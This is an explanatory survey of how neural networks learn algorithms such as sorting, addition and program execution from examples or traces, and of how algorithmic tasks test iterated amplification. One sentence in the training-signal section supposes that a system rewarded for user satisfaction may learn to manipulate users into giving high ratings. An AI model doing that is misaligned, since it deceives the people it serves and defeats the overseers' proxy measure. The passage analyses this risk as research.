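# Learning algorithms from examples: what algorithmic tasks show about neural networks and about iterated amplification

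## What algorithmic tasks can test

A neural network can learn from examples, without anyone programming in the steps, to carry out an algorithm such as one for sorting a list of numbers or finding the shortest route through a graph. A training program gives the network many inputs, compares its outputs with the correct ones, and after each comparison adjusts the network's numerical weights to make the correct outputs slightly more probable. If training succeeds, the network also gives correct outputs for new inputs, and researchers then have to find out what it has learned.

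An *algorithmic task* is a task for which a short program can produce both the instances and the correct answers, called the *ground truth*. A sorting program can supply unlimited lists of any length with their correct answers, whereas photographs and medical records are limited in number and the people who label them make mistakes. In *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, Davidovich and Ringel (2026) point out that computer scientists also know how much computation many of these problems require. A researcher can therefore sometimes show, without looking inside a network, that it performs too few operations to carry out the general procedure and so cannot have learned it.

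Most networks in this literature are either recurrent networks or transformers. A *recurrent network* reads its input one symbol at a time and, after each symbol, uses the same learned rule to update its hidden state, a fixed-size list of numbers. It therefore performs more steps of computation on a longer input. A *transformer*, the design behind current large language models, takes in all the symbols at once and passes them through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, every position collects information from other positions through a weighted average called attention. Because the number of layers does not grow with the input, a transformer that answers in a single pass cannot simply repeat one step for every symbol.

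### Sorting as an example

Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained small transformers to sort. In their basic set-up, a program draws 16 different integers at random from a fixed range, such as 1 to 256. The network receives them in random order, followed by a separator symbol, and has to output them one at a time from smallest to largest. For the list 41, 7, 203, 8, the correct output is 7, 8, 41, 203. The input represents each number as a symbol that doesn't indicate its size, so the network also has to learn the order of the integers from the examples.

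The program draws new lists for every training step. Over 60,000 steps of 4,096 lists each, the network sees about 250 million of some 2 × 10³⁸ possible lists, so it cannot succeed by memorizing answers. If it succeeds, it must have learned some rule, but testing it on more lists of 16 does little to show which one.

Two common measures of the output are token accuracy, the share of individual numbers that are correct, and sequence accuracy, or exact match, the share of lists with no mistakes. Exact match suits algorithmic tasks better, because a list of 16 numbers with two swapped is not sorted even though the other 14 are right. It is also harsher on long lists. A network that gets each number right with probability 99.9%, independently of the others, sorts 98% of lists of 16 correctly but only 82% of lists of 200.

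Accuracy on yes-or-no tasks needs correcting because guessing earns 50%. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) rescales it as (a − b)/(1 − b), where a is the measured accuracy and b is the accuracy of guessing. The paper counts a task as solved at a rescaled score of 90%, which a network reaches by answering 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly. For tasks whose answer is a sequence, such as binary addition, the paper uses exact match without rescaling.

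### Why a high score at the training size proves little

*Length generalization* means correctly solving instances larger than any in training. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) formalizes the problem as training a language model on inputs of length at most L and having it solve problems longer than L at test time. In an example from *The Imitation Game* (2025), a model generalizes in this sense if it trains on additions of 10 to 30 digits and can then add numbers of 30 to 50 digits.

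Failure usually comes from a *shortcut*, a learned rule that gives right answers on the training distribution (the mix of inputs that training draws from) without carrying out the general procedure. The following numbers, which are calculated and not taken from any experiment, illustrate how bad a shortcut can be and still look good.

Suppose that a network sorts lists of different integers between 1 and 1,800, and that its rule works on every list except those that contain three consecutive integers, such as 640, 641 and 642. There are 1,798 such trios. A random list of 16 contains any given one of them with probability (16 × 15 × 14)/(1,800 × 1,799 × 1,798), about 6 in ten million, so about one list in a thousand contains a trio at all. The network scores 99.9%. Longer lists fill the same range more densely. In general the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is (N + 1)/(K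 + 1) for K numbers drawn from 1 to N, and as the gap shrinks, trios become common:

| Length of list | Average gap | Lists containing a trio | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 106 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 32 | 55 | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| 64 | 28 | 7% | 93% |
| 100 | 18 | 25% | 75% |
| 200 | 9 | 90% | 10% |

The rule is the same in every row, and only the inputs change. More than a third of the time, a test on 1,000 random lists of 16 numbers would include no list on which the rule fails. The score at length 16 can also rank two networks in the wrong order. The network described earlier, which follows the right procedure but gets one number in a thousand wrong, scores 98% at length 16, lower than the flawed network. At length 200 it scores 82%, while the flawed network scores 10%. This pattern is plausible, since Gatmiry and colleagues found that some of their trained transformers fail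 on closely spaced numbers, which are rare in lists of 16 and common in longer ones.

Experiments on *parity*, the task of telling whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, had already shown that accuracy at the training size is a poor guide to accuracy beyond it. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned pretrained language models of 244 million to 64 billion parameters on strings of 10 to 21 bits. Accuracy was near perfect at those lengths and fell outside them, and the larger models did hardly better. In a second experiment, every string had 30 bits and only the number of ones varied. Networks trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones scored 100% within that range and about as well as guessing outside it. Networks with the same design, the same data and nearly the same error on the training distribution also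 differed widely at other lengths, depending on settings such as the learning rate. If two networks perform the same at the training size, more testing at that size cannot show which will do better at other lengths.

A step-by-step procedure for parity reads the bits in order and flips a one-bit memory at each 1. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that transformers instead count all the ones at once and then look up whether the count is odd. The lookup is reliable only for counts covered in training. Their transformers lost accuracy when the share of ones moved away from the 50% used in training, but recurrent networks did not.

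The word "shortcut" has two senses in this literature. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses it for a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. Liu and colleagues use it for a computation that gives exactly the right result with far fewer layers than the procedure has steps. For example, counting the ones and taking the remainder after division by two is a valid way to compute parity. It becomes a shortcut in the first sense when the network has only partly learned it and gets the remainder right for some counts but not others.

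These results date from 2022, and later results are more mixed. Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers on instances up to size 32 and tested them up to size 256, with 27 combinations of model size and positional encoding (the scheme by which a transformer marks the order of its inputs). The transformers generalized to larger sizes on some tasks, such as deciding whether most of the bits in a string are ones, but not on others. They learned to track brackets nested at most four deep at every size up to 256 when they trained at that size, but none that trained only up to size 32 stayed above the 90% threshold up to size 256. The researchers also tested five large pretrained models with reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering) switched off, and these succeeded robustly on only two of the simplest tasks. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most task settings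 up to size 128.

A network that fails on longer inputs may still have learned the right rule. A transformer may go wrong at position 200 only because training never used that position. Liu and colleagues tested this by shifting positions at random during training so that the network saw all of them, and accuracy at new lengths improved but did not become perfect. Attention also tends to spread more thinly as the input grows, so Davidovich and Ringel think that requiring perfect extrapolation is too strict. They say that a transformer has *captured* a task if, after initial training up to size T₀, it keeps its accuracy at any larger size T with a little extra training, on a number of examples proportional to log(T/T₀). Going from size 16 to 256 then allows only twice as many extra examples as going from 16 to 64. They argue that if the number of examples grew much faster, the network could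 relearn the task instead of adjusting to the new size. They found evidence that transformers capture sorting by this standard, but no evidence that they capture shortest paths.

However, success after extra training is weaker evidence of what the network had learned at length 16 than success without any. In the illustration above, nine in ten lists of length 200 contain a trio, so even a small batch of extra examples would expose the network to many cases of the kind it had got wrong.

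A *curriculum* is a schedule that trains on small or easy instances before large or hard ones. *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (2020) gives the original formal definition, a sequence of training criteria in which harder examples gradually gain weight and the training set grows. Curricula matter here because many algorithmic tasks are too hard to learn from large instances straight away. They also affect how to interpret results. If the schedule ends at size 64, a test at size 64 measures performance at a size the model trained on, even if training began with smaller instances.

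### Where the training signal comes from

In the tasks so far, the network has been given the correct answer to every training example. A *training signal* is information about how well a learner did, such as labels, rewards or demonstrations, and someone or something has to supply it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where this signal can come from.

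For some tasks, a program can supply the training signal. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a post that accompanied the paper on iterated amplification, gives the examples of counting the score in a game of Go and checking that a list is in order. For other tasks, a human has to supply the signal, either by doing the task, such as labelling an image, or by judging how well a machine did it. Driving is one of these tasks, since no short program defines what counts as driving well.

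Some tasks are too large for a human to perform or to judge. Christiano and colleagues mention setting economic policy, designing a transit system and managing the security of a large computer network. If developers waited to see how a transit system turned out, each data point would, by their estimate, arrive with a delay of ten years. In practice developers use a proxy, something measurable that tends to go along with what they want. For example, they might use user satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. But optimizing hard for a proxy can break that correlation. A system that is rewarded in training for satisfied users may learn to manipulate them into giving high ratings.

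Training methods for this last kind of task are hard to test. If somebody used one to train a model to design transit systems, nobody could tell whether it had worked, because the method is meant for tasks whose results people can't judge. So researchers first try it on tasks where a program can compute the answers. They hide these labels from the learner during training and use them only to score it. OpenAI describes its test tasks as having direct algorithmic solutions "which we pretend we don't know". Researchers can also train another network on the labels in the ordinary way and measure how much performance the new method loses by not using them.

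Christiano and colleagues used this design to test iterated amplification, in which a model learns from answers that a supervisor assembles from the model's own answers to smaller questions. The test is meaningful only if the model is trained as though the ground truth were unavailable, and this applies to the curriculum too. Instances grew from size 8 to size 64, and the size increased whenever the model matched at least 85% of the answers in its training data. Under amplification those answers came from the method itself, so the schedule did not use the ground truth.

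Such a test cannot show whether the pretence resembles the real case. A human supervisor would have to split up the transit problem, whereas a hand-written program split up the questions in these experiments. Christiano and colleagues say their results do not show whether humans can split up interesting tasks. Because conditions were about as favourable as they could be, failure on algorithmic tasks would have been strong evidence against the method, but success is weaker evidence for it.

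Algorithmic tasks can test whether a network learned the procedure or a shortcut that happens to work at the sizes it trained on, and whether the training method worked without labels. An experiment can answer one of these questions without answering the other. Christiano and colleagues tested on instances of size 8 to 64, the same range they used in training, so a high score is evidence about the method but little evidence of how the network would perform at size 200. They expected that the trained model might solve a task in a totally different way from the decomposition that produced its training data.

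## Learning to run programs from outputs and from traces

Running a computer program is an algorithmic task for which the correct answers come from an interpreter, the software that carries out a program line by line. Researchers have trained networks on this task using either the output alone, which is the number the program prints, or an *execution trace*, which is a record of the program's intermediate steps. A trace contains far more information per example, but recording one requires already having the procedure.

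### Predicting what a program prints

Zaremba and Sutskever (2014), in *Learning to Execute*, trained a recurrent network to read a short program one character at a time and then write the number the program prints. One of their Python programs sets j to 8584, adds 920 to j eight times in a loop, sets b to 1500 + j, and prints b + 7567. The correct output is 25011, followed by a full stop to mark the end. The network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), which has memory cells that can hold information over many steps. It had about 2.5 million weights and started with no information about what "+" means or that 7 comes after 6.

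The programs combine addition, subtraction, multiplication, variable assignments, if-expressions and for-loops, and end with one print statement. A network that reads its input once with a fixed amount of memory cannot perform every computation, so Zaremba and Sutskever used only programs that can be evaluated in a single left-to-right pass. They excluded loops inside loops and kept one factor of every multiplication small. Two parameters set the difficulty. *Length* is the number of digits in the integers, so at length 4 the generator draws them from 1 to 10,000. *Nesting* is the number of times the generator may combine operations.

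They compared four training schedules:

- The baseline used programs of the target length and nesting from the start.
- The naive curriculum began at length 1 and nesting 1 and raised the length whenever learning stalled. On reaching the target length, it raised the nesting by one and went back to length 1.
- The mixed strategy drew a random length and nesting for every example, up to the target values.
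- The combined strategy took some examples from the naive curriculum and the rest from the mixed one.

The combined strategy beat the baseline at every setting of the program task, while the naive curriculum sometimes did worse than no curriculum. The combined strategy also reached 99% accuracy on a separate task, adding two 9-digit numbers. Zaremba and Sutskever suggest that a network trained only on 5-digit numbers spreads the five digits over its whole hidden state, so it has to rearrange everything when 6-digit numbers arrive. Mixing in hard examples from the beginning would prevent this.

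These accuracies can seem more impressive than they are because they count correct characters, not correct whole outputs. Guessing among the 12 possible output characters would get about 8% right. The network was also given the correct earlier digits at test time, a practice known as teacher forcing. When it predicted the fourth digit, for example, it saw the true first three, even if it had predicted them wrong. Zaremba and Sutskever say that accuracy would almost surely be lower if the network had to generate the whole output on its own.

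The network's measured accuracy depends heavily on whether we count correct characters or fully correct outputs. For programs of length 4 and nesting 1, the paper prints ten sample outputs from the network trained with the combined strategy. Counting minus signs and full stops, 47 of the 55 characters are right, or 85%. Only four of the ten outputs are fully right, and two of those four programs only print a number that appears in their text. The six wrong outputs all have the correct first and last digits but contain errors in between, such as 5229 for 5259 and 48009 for 48369. A rule that estimates the rough size of the answer and works out the last digit separately would make this kind of mistake, since the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of its terms.

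Ten examples can't establish that the network uses such a rule, but the pattern fits Zaremba and Sutskever's criticism of their own work. They point out that a network can score high but not perfectly by memorizing partial results, and that they don't know how far theirs is from the correct algorithm because they tested it on the same distribution they trained it on.

### Supervising every step

In *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, Reed and de Freitas (2015) used far fewer examples, each containing much more information. Their model, the NPI, learns to run a library of small programs that call one another. Its core is an LSTM that chooses the next step. A memory holds an embedding (a learned list of numbers) for each program and a key for looking it up. An encoder turns the model's current observations into a fixed-size list of numbers.

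The data sits outside the network, in an environment. For addition, the environment is a scratch pad with two rows for the input numbers, one for the carries and one for the result. Each row has a pointer, and the core receives only the four symbols under the pointers. At every step, the core outputs a probability that the current program has finished, the key of the next program to call, and arguments to pass to it. When one program calls another, the model saves the caller's hidden state, starts the new program with a blank one, and restores the saved state when the call returns.

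To add 96 and 125, the trained model runs the program ADD, which starts with all pointers on the rightmost column and calls ADD1 to add a single column.

| Column | Sum | What the model does | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 6 + 5 = 11 | ADD1 writes 1 and calls CARRY; LSHIFT moves the pointers left | 1 |
| Tens | 9 + 2 + 1 = 12 | ADD1 writes 2 and calls CARRY; LSHIFT moves the pointers left | 21 |
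| Hundreds | 1 + 1 = 2 | ADD1 writes 2; LSHIFT moves the pointers left | 221 |

CARRY moves the carry pointer one column to the left, writes a 1 there, and moves the pointer back. Each step of such a trace is a separate training example. The model receives the observation, the current program and its arguments, and has to predict the next program, the next arguments and whether to stop. Because the trace includes the steps for carrying, the model doesn't have to discover them.

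For sorting, Reed and de Freitas used bubble sort, which sweeps through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. They trained the NPI on 64 traces for each length from 2 to 20, or 1,216 in all. It could then sort lists of single digits up to a length of about 60, whereas an ordinary LSTM trained on 1,216 examples without traces failed beyond length 25. On lists of 20, the NPI sorted almost perfectly after 8 examples, while the LSTM needed more than 250. The NPI learned from the traces what to do at each point of a sweep, but on lists of 60 or more its pointers made sweeps with the wrong number of steps.

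On addition, the NPI trained on numbers of up to 20 digits and made no errors at any length tested, up to 3,000 digits. This is weaker evidence for traces than it seems, because Reed and de Freitas also built an LSTM that, without traces but with twice as many examples, generalized to just over 2,000 digits. It received the digits in pairs, starting from the right, and wrote each digit of the answer immediately. A version that received the same pairs but wrote the answer only afterwards barely got past 5 digits. For addition, then, much of the benefit came from arranging the work so that each step needs only the digits at hand, and that arrangement, like the traces, had to come from someone who already knew how to add.

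### Recursive traces and a proof

Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, kept the NPI's design and changed the traces. In the original addition trace, ADD loops over the columns, calling ADD1 and LSHIFT once for each and carrying its hidden state from one column to the next. In the new trace, ADD deals with one column and then calls ADD again to do the rest. A program that calls itself on a smaller piece of the problem is *recursive*. Because every call begins with a blank hidden state, the network is in the same state at column 3,000 as at column 1, and it can't come to depend on how many columns it has processed.

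They tested this on addition, bubble sort and two further tasks. Quicksort picks one element, moves the smaller ones in front of it, and sorts the two parts separately. Topological sort puts the points of a graph in an order such that every arrow points forward. The accuracies below come from 30 random problems at each size:

| Task | Training traces | Test size | Loops | Recursion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
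| Bubble sort | 100, lists of at most 2 | 3 | 6.7% | 100% |
| Bubble sort | 100, lists of at most 2 | 20 | 0% | 100% |
| Quicksort | 4, lists of 5 | 11 | 73.3% | 100% |
| Quicksort | 4, lists of 5 | 20 | 30% | 100% |
| Topological sort | 1, graph of 5 points | 5 | 6.7% | 100% |
| Topological sort | 1, graph of 5 points | 70 | 0% | 100% |

The programs with loops scored so low partly because the training sets were tiny. On addition, with 200 traces, both versions succeeded at every length up to 5,000 digits. Bubble sort has three places where a recursive call can replace a loop. When Cai and colleagues replaced only the outermost loop, accuracy was 23% at length 3 and zero at length 8.

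Recursion also makes it possible to prove that the network is correct, whereas a test on thirty random problems can easily miss a rare failure. The network's next step depends only on its weights and on the inputs it has received since the current call began. In recursive addition, a call to ADD runs for a fixed number of steps and involves only two neighbouring columns, and each cell can hold only a few symbols. So the number of input sequences possible within one call is finite, however long the numbers are.

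Call the set of these sequences V, the network M and the correct reference program P. What has to be checked is that

M(i) = P(i) for every i in V,

meaning that after each possible sequence of inputs the network takes the same next step as the reference program. The rest follows by induction. Both start from the same scratch pad. If they have agreed on every step so far, the scratch pads are still identical, the inputs to the current call form a sequence in V, and so they agree on the next step as well. With loops this argument fails, because a longer number produces a longer sequence within a single call and V has no end. In the language of recursion, the check covers the *base cases*, where a program stops without calling itself, and the *reduction rules*, which turn a problem into a smaller one.

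Cai and colleagues then looked for problems that together produce every sequence in V. For addition they needed 20,181 problems, assuming the two numbers have equal length and no leading zeros. Topological sort took 73 graphs, and quicksort took a single list of ten numbers. The trained networks matched the reference program on all of these problems. Since the addition network had trained on only 200 traces, it must have generalized correctly to many steps that were not in those traces.

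The proof shows that one particular set of trained weights reproduces P, including any mistakes in P. It also assumes that the environment, which compares the numbers, does so correctly. In quicksort, the network receives only the answers to four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the current element is at most as large as the one it is being compared with. Because it never receives the numbers themselves, one list of ten can cover every case. For bubble sort, Cai and colleagues had to replace an encoder that showed the digits with one that reports which of the two numbers is larger before the check became manageable. They proved that the network makes the right calls in the right order, given correct comparisons. They note that the method fails for inputs such as handwritten digits or speech, where there are far too many possible observations to list.

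### What the traces presuppose

Anyone who can write recursive traces for quicksort already knows the algorithm in recursive form, including how to divide it into named subprograms. They could write an ordinary program of a few lines that sorts without any training. Full traces are therefore useless for obtaining an algorithm that nobody has. The hints in the CLRS benchmark, a collection of textbook algorithms, also come from existing programs.

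Traces make more sense when people know only part of the procedure. In Reed and de Freitas's third task, the model moved a camera around a picture of a car until it reached a standard view. The traces specified which camera moves to make, but the network had to learn to recognize the car's current angle from pixels, which no short program can do. It succeeded on 89% of tests with car models it had not trained on.

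Later researchers have tried to train these models with less information. *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning* (2019) combined the NPI with reinforcement learning and a search procedure from AlphaZero, a system that learned board games through self-play. The user could still specify which programs may call which others. Iterated amplification requires even less information. It needs a supervisor who can split a question into parts, but only during training.

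Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, left the hierarchy of calls out of the traces. The expert that produces the traces is a small machine that moves over a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The learner receives what the expert reads, what it writes and where it moves, but not its internal state, so the learner has to learn what to remember. After training on 25 traces of binary addition with at most 3 digits, it added numbers of 5,000 digits, the longest tested. Decimal multiplication took 10,000 traces with at most 5 digits and worked up to 1,000 digits, again the longest tested. A test counted as a pass only if every write and every move matched the expert's. Teacher forcing doesn't affect a pass, because there are no mistakes for it to correct.

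They also extracted a discrete machine from each trained network and proved it equivalent to the expert. Their proof for the networks themselves rests on further assumptions, which they support with experiments.

Papazov and colleagues base their case for traces over outputs on Gold's 1967 theorem that no method can learn to identify every computable function from pairs of inputs and outputs, however many it receives. Their kind of traces avoids this limit. However, the theorem is about the class of all computable functions, so it doesn't rule out learning addition from sums. They also designed the expert by hand in all these experiments, so although the learner was told less about the algorithm, someone still had to know it.

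The objection is much weaker if the algorithm to be learned is an interpreter. An interpreter is a single procedure that people already have, and a network that learned it could run programs that never appeared in training. Papazov and colleagues trained a network of 4,335 weights on traces of an interpreter for Turing machines (simple abstract computers). The 75 traces showed the interpreter running five programs on inputs of up to 5 symbols. The network then ran those programs and five new ones correctly on inputs of up to 500 symbols.

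### Language models that predict execution

Python can record a trace of any program it runs, so nobody has to write the traces by hand. In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) trained Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion parameters, on such traces of more than 120 million functions. Each training text gives the source code, then alternates between the values of the local variables and the line that Python executes next.

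To measure the effect of traces, the team trained smaller models of 8 billion parameters with and without them. On CruxEval, a test in which a model predicts what a short Python function returns, traces raised accuracy from 44.6% to 73.9%. Accuracy at predicting an input that leads to a given output rose less, from 45.8% to 51.5%. At this size, better prediction of what code does did not make the model better at repairing it. The score on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real bugs to fix, was 18.6% without traces and 18.4% with them.

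The full model allows a more direct comparison between the two kinds of supervision. The table gives its CruxEval accuracy before and after reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewarded correct solutions to coding and mathematics problems:

| How the model answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 67.8% | 66.6% |
| After writing a full trace | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| After reasoning in ordinary language | 83.3% | 94.3% |

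Rewarding correct results hardly changed the score with traces but raised the score with reasoning by 11 points, which put reasoning ahead. Reasoning also used more tokens (pieces of text), an average of 1,164 per answer against 497 for a trace. In 2014, a network that learned from outputs had to do all the work inside its hidden state. A language model can write down intermediate steps, and a reward for the right output can then improve those steps without anyone specifying them. This model had already trained on millions of traces, some of them rewritten in ordinary language, so the result does not show that rewards alone would have been enough. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) deliberately combines traces and rewards by training on about 80 million plain-language descriptions of traces, then using reinforcement learning on predicting outputs.

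Other projects have changed what a trace contains. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) uses a language model to insert 15 to 25 reporting points into existing programs, then runs the programs in isolation. It discards files with empty or inconsistent traces, which removes about three quarters of them. The models in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) predict the program's state after a debugger command, such as running to a chosen line, without having to write out every line on the way.

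CruxEval functions are short, so high scores on CruxEval are weak evidence of length generalization. *An empirical study on the limitation of Transformers in program trace generation* (2025) found that transformers were nearly perfect on programs like those in training but unreliable on longer programs and longer traces. Larger models may not fix this. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), transformers were trained on traces of puzzles of sizes 1 to 7, and their success at sizes 8 to 10 depended much more on the kind of puzzle than on model size.

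*Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) is closer to the approach of Cai and colleagues. Training traces have at most 128 lines, and test traces have up to 7,552. The model never has to read a whole trace, because a method named PENCIL keeps the input at each step within 4,096 tokens. A transcript that kept every earlier step would exceed that limit on many simple programs. Limiting the input makes a late step in a long run look much like an early one, as the blank hidden state of a recursive call does.

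In everyday use, a coding system would run a program rather than predict its result, so *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) separates systems that can run code from "model-only" prediction. When they can't run code, the strongest general models now do well with simple control flow. When *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) asked models whether programs would ever stop, OpenAI's GPT-5 made almost no errors on loops, arrays and recursion. Its mistakes were mostly on programs that do several things at once. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) found that accuracy generally falls as a program makes more decisions as it runs, but that the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro did not.

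A model that makes good predictions about Python may be applying the rules of the language, or it may be relying on having seen a great deal of Python. Zaremba and Sutskever could ignore this problem because their network learned every symbol from scratch. Replacing each character with another throughout the data would therefore have made no difference.

Webb and Ramapuram (2026), in *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation*, built Cadmus to make such controlled experiments possible. They invented a small language in which 34+7= means that 3 + 4 equals 7, and trained a transformer with 280 million parameters on 80 million programs that evaluate to true. Training cost less than $200. The model receives no traces. One test gave it programs that compute two numbers, and it had to choose the symbol that correctly compares them. It was right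 every time within the range of values used in training, while GPT-5, working from written instructions, scored 95%. The test favored Cadmus, because GPT-5 had not trained on the language.

In a more informative test, Webb and Ramapuram renamed the symbols, so that 9, for example, stood for the number 6. The instructions explained every symbol, but GPT-5 could no longer give useful answers, even when allowed more output tokens. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) reports a similar weakness in open-source coding models. The models received formal rules for a programming language and had to predict whether a program would run or break a rule. Their accuracy dropped sharply when the rules swapped or disguised the keywords.

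Cadmus has no such habits from other training, but it did not learn arithmetic in general either. When the two numbers were equal and outside its training range, it chose the right symbol only 46% of the time on average.

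## Two networks built to learn algorithms: the Neural GPU and the differentiable neural computer

In 2015 and 2016, two groups at Google designed new kinds of neural network to learn algorithms from correct outputs alone. The Neural GPU, from Google Brain, performs more computation steps on longer inputs. The differentiable neural computer, from Google DeepMind, has a separate memory that it can write to and search. Christiano and colleagues cite both as examples of earlier work that, unlike iterated amplification, needs the ground truth for every training example.

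### How the Neural GPU computes

A recurrent network that reads its input once does work proportional to the input's length. Schoolbook multiplication takes more work, because the number of single-bit products grows with the square of the length, from 400 for two 20-bit numbers to four million for two 2,000-bit numbers. Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, therefore designed a network whose computation also grows with the square of the input's length.

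The Neural GPU begins by copying the whole input into a grid. The grid is n cells long, one for each input symbol, and four cells wide, and every cell holds 24 numbers. The symbols go into the first column, and all the other cells start at zero. The network then updates all the cells at once with the rule

new s = u ⊙ s + (1 − u) ⊙ tanh(U ∗ (r ⊙ s) + B).

Here s is the current content of the grid, and ⊙ multiplies two grids entry by entry. The symbol ∗ stands for a *convolution*, which computes new numbers for each cell from the 3 × 3 block of cells around it, using the same learned weights U everywhere. B is a learned constant, and tanh maps the result to between −1 and 1. The gates u and r are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from s with further convolutions. A cell keeps its old content where u is close to 1 and takes the new value where u is close to 0. The gate r controls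 how much of the old content goes into that new value.

Two such updates, with different weights, make up one step. The network performs n steps on an input of n symbols and then reads the answer from the first column. Longer inputs need more steps because information moves only a few cells per step, so a bit at one end of a long number takes many steps to affect the other end. Two d-bit numbers and the sign between them take up n = 2d + 1 symbols. Going from 20 bits to 2,000 raises n from 41 to 4,001, so the network performs about 98 times as many steps on 98 times as many cells, which is about 9,500 times the computation. The number of weights stays at about 30,000.

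A *cellular automaton* is a grid of cells that all follow the same local rule. Kaiser and Sutskever point out that a cellular automaton can multiply two n-bit numbers in a number of steps proportional to n, so a Neural GPU has enough steps to do it. Whether training would find such a procedure was an open question.

### From 20 bits to 2,000

They trained the network on binary numbers of up to 20 bits, with 10,000 random examples at each length. Training moved on to longer numbers once the network got a set share of outputs fully right, such as 90%, but a fifth of the batches used a random length between 1 and 20. The input presented the two numbers one after the other, so the Neural GPU had to learn to match up their digits. The LSTM that added 2,000-digit numbers in Reed and de Freitas's experiments received the digits already paired.

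The table gives exact-match accuracy for the Neural GPU, for a recurrent network with an added stack (a memory in which only the top item is accessible), and for an LSTM with attention:

| Task | Neural GPU | Network with stack | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 20 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition, 25 bits | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Addition, 100 bits | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Addition, 2,000 bits | 100% | 0% | 0% |
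| Multiplication, 20 bits | 100% | not tested | 0% |
| Multiplication, 2,000 bits | 100% | not tested | 0% |

The LSTM was trained with the same techniques, including the curriculum, so much of the difference comes from the Neural GPU's design. The Neural GPU also learned to copy, reverse and duplicate sequences and to sort bits. Kaiser and Sutskever again found no errors on these tasks at any length they tried.

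Each of these results comes from the best of 729 trained networks, which differed in their random seeds (the numbers that fix the starting weights and the order of the data) and in six settings such as the learning rate. Many of the 729 usually worked at 40 or even 200 bits, but only a few worked without error at 2,000. For multiplication, almost all of them fitted the training data, so the few good ones could not be identified from their training scores.

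Training also needed special techniques. Dropout, which randomly sets a small share of the grid's values to zero during training, was necessary for multiplication to work at 2,000 bits. The network also started with several sets of weights, often six, and rotated through them from step to step. A gradually increasing penalty then pulled the sets together until they could be merged into one. Without this technique, the network had trouble even fitting the multiplication examples. Long decimal multiplication failed altogether.

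Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, taught the Neural GPU to multiply decimal numbers using larger networks and a more detailed curriculum. With 128 numbers per cell, the network failed when it trained only on decimal numbers, but succeeded when it learned multiplication in base 2, then base 4, then base 10. Using base 5 instead of base 4 worked less well.

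They also measured how often a run succeeds, using about 15 seeds on each of 13 tasks. With 128 numbers per cell, 99% of runs brought the training error below 1%, but only 53% had an error below 1% on longer inputs. Doubling the size to 256 left the success rate on longer inputs at 53%.

### The long carry

Price and colleagues then tested networks that were more than 99% accurate on long random numbers and found additions on which they regularly failed. The difficult case is a carry that has to travel through many columns. A small example is 127 + 1, which in eight-bit binary is 01111111 + 00000001:

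| Column, from the right | Bits | Carry in | Bit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 to 7 | 1 + 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 + 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer is 10000000. If the last bit of the second number were 0, the answer would be 01111111, which differs in all eight places. A network that drops the carry halfway through gets every bit to the left of that point wrong.

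We can work out how rare this is. In random binary numbers, a column contains two ones with probability 1/4, and this starts a carry. A column contains exactly one 1 with probability 1/2, and this passes an incoming carry on. (With two ones, a column produces a carry whether or not one comes in, and with two zeros it stops the carry.) The probability that a carry starts in a given column and moves at least k places is therefore

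1/4 × (1/2)ᵏ⁻¹ = 1/2ᵏ⁺¹.

For the seven places in the example, this is 1 in 256. Price and colleagues give the probability as 1/2ᵏ, which falls at the same rate.

Their binary networks typically failed when a carry had to move more than about 20 places. In a pair of random 2,000-bit numbers, a carry of 21 or more places can start in any of 1,980 columns, with probability 1/2²² in each, so about one pair in 2,100 contains one. A network that failed on every such pair would still score 99.95%. A test on 1,000 random pairs would include no such carry 62% of the time. Longer random lists quickly exposed the flaw in the sorting illustration, but testing on longer random numbers hardly helps here, because long carries stay rare even in very long numbers.

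Long carries are just as rare in training. One in two million random pairs of 20-bit numbers produces a carry through all 20 columns, and Kaiser and Sutskever's training set had 10,000 pairs of that length. Price and colleagues added training examples with long carries, but a carry in 20-digit numbers can span at most 20 digits. Their networks usually handled carries of length 20 and failed at length 30.

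In decimal addition, most networks stopped working reliably after six digits. A column passes on an incoming carry only if its digits add up to exactly 9, which happens one time in ten, and this makes long carries rare. Among random pairs of 100-digit numbers, about one in 24,000 should contain a carry of seven or more places.

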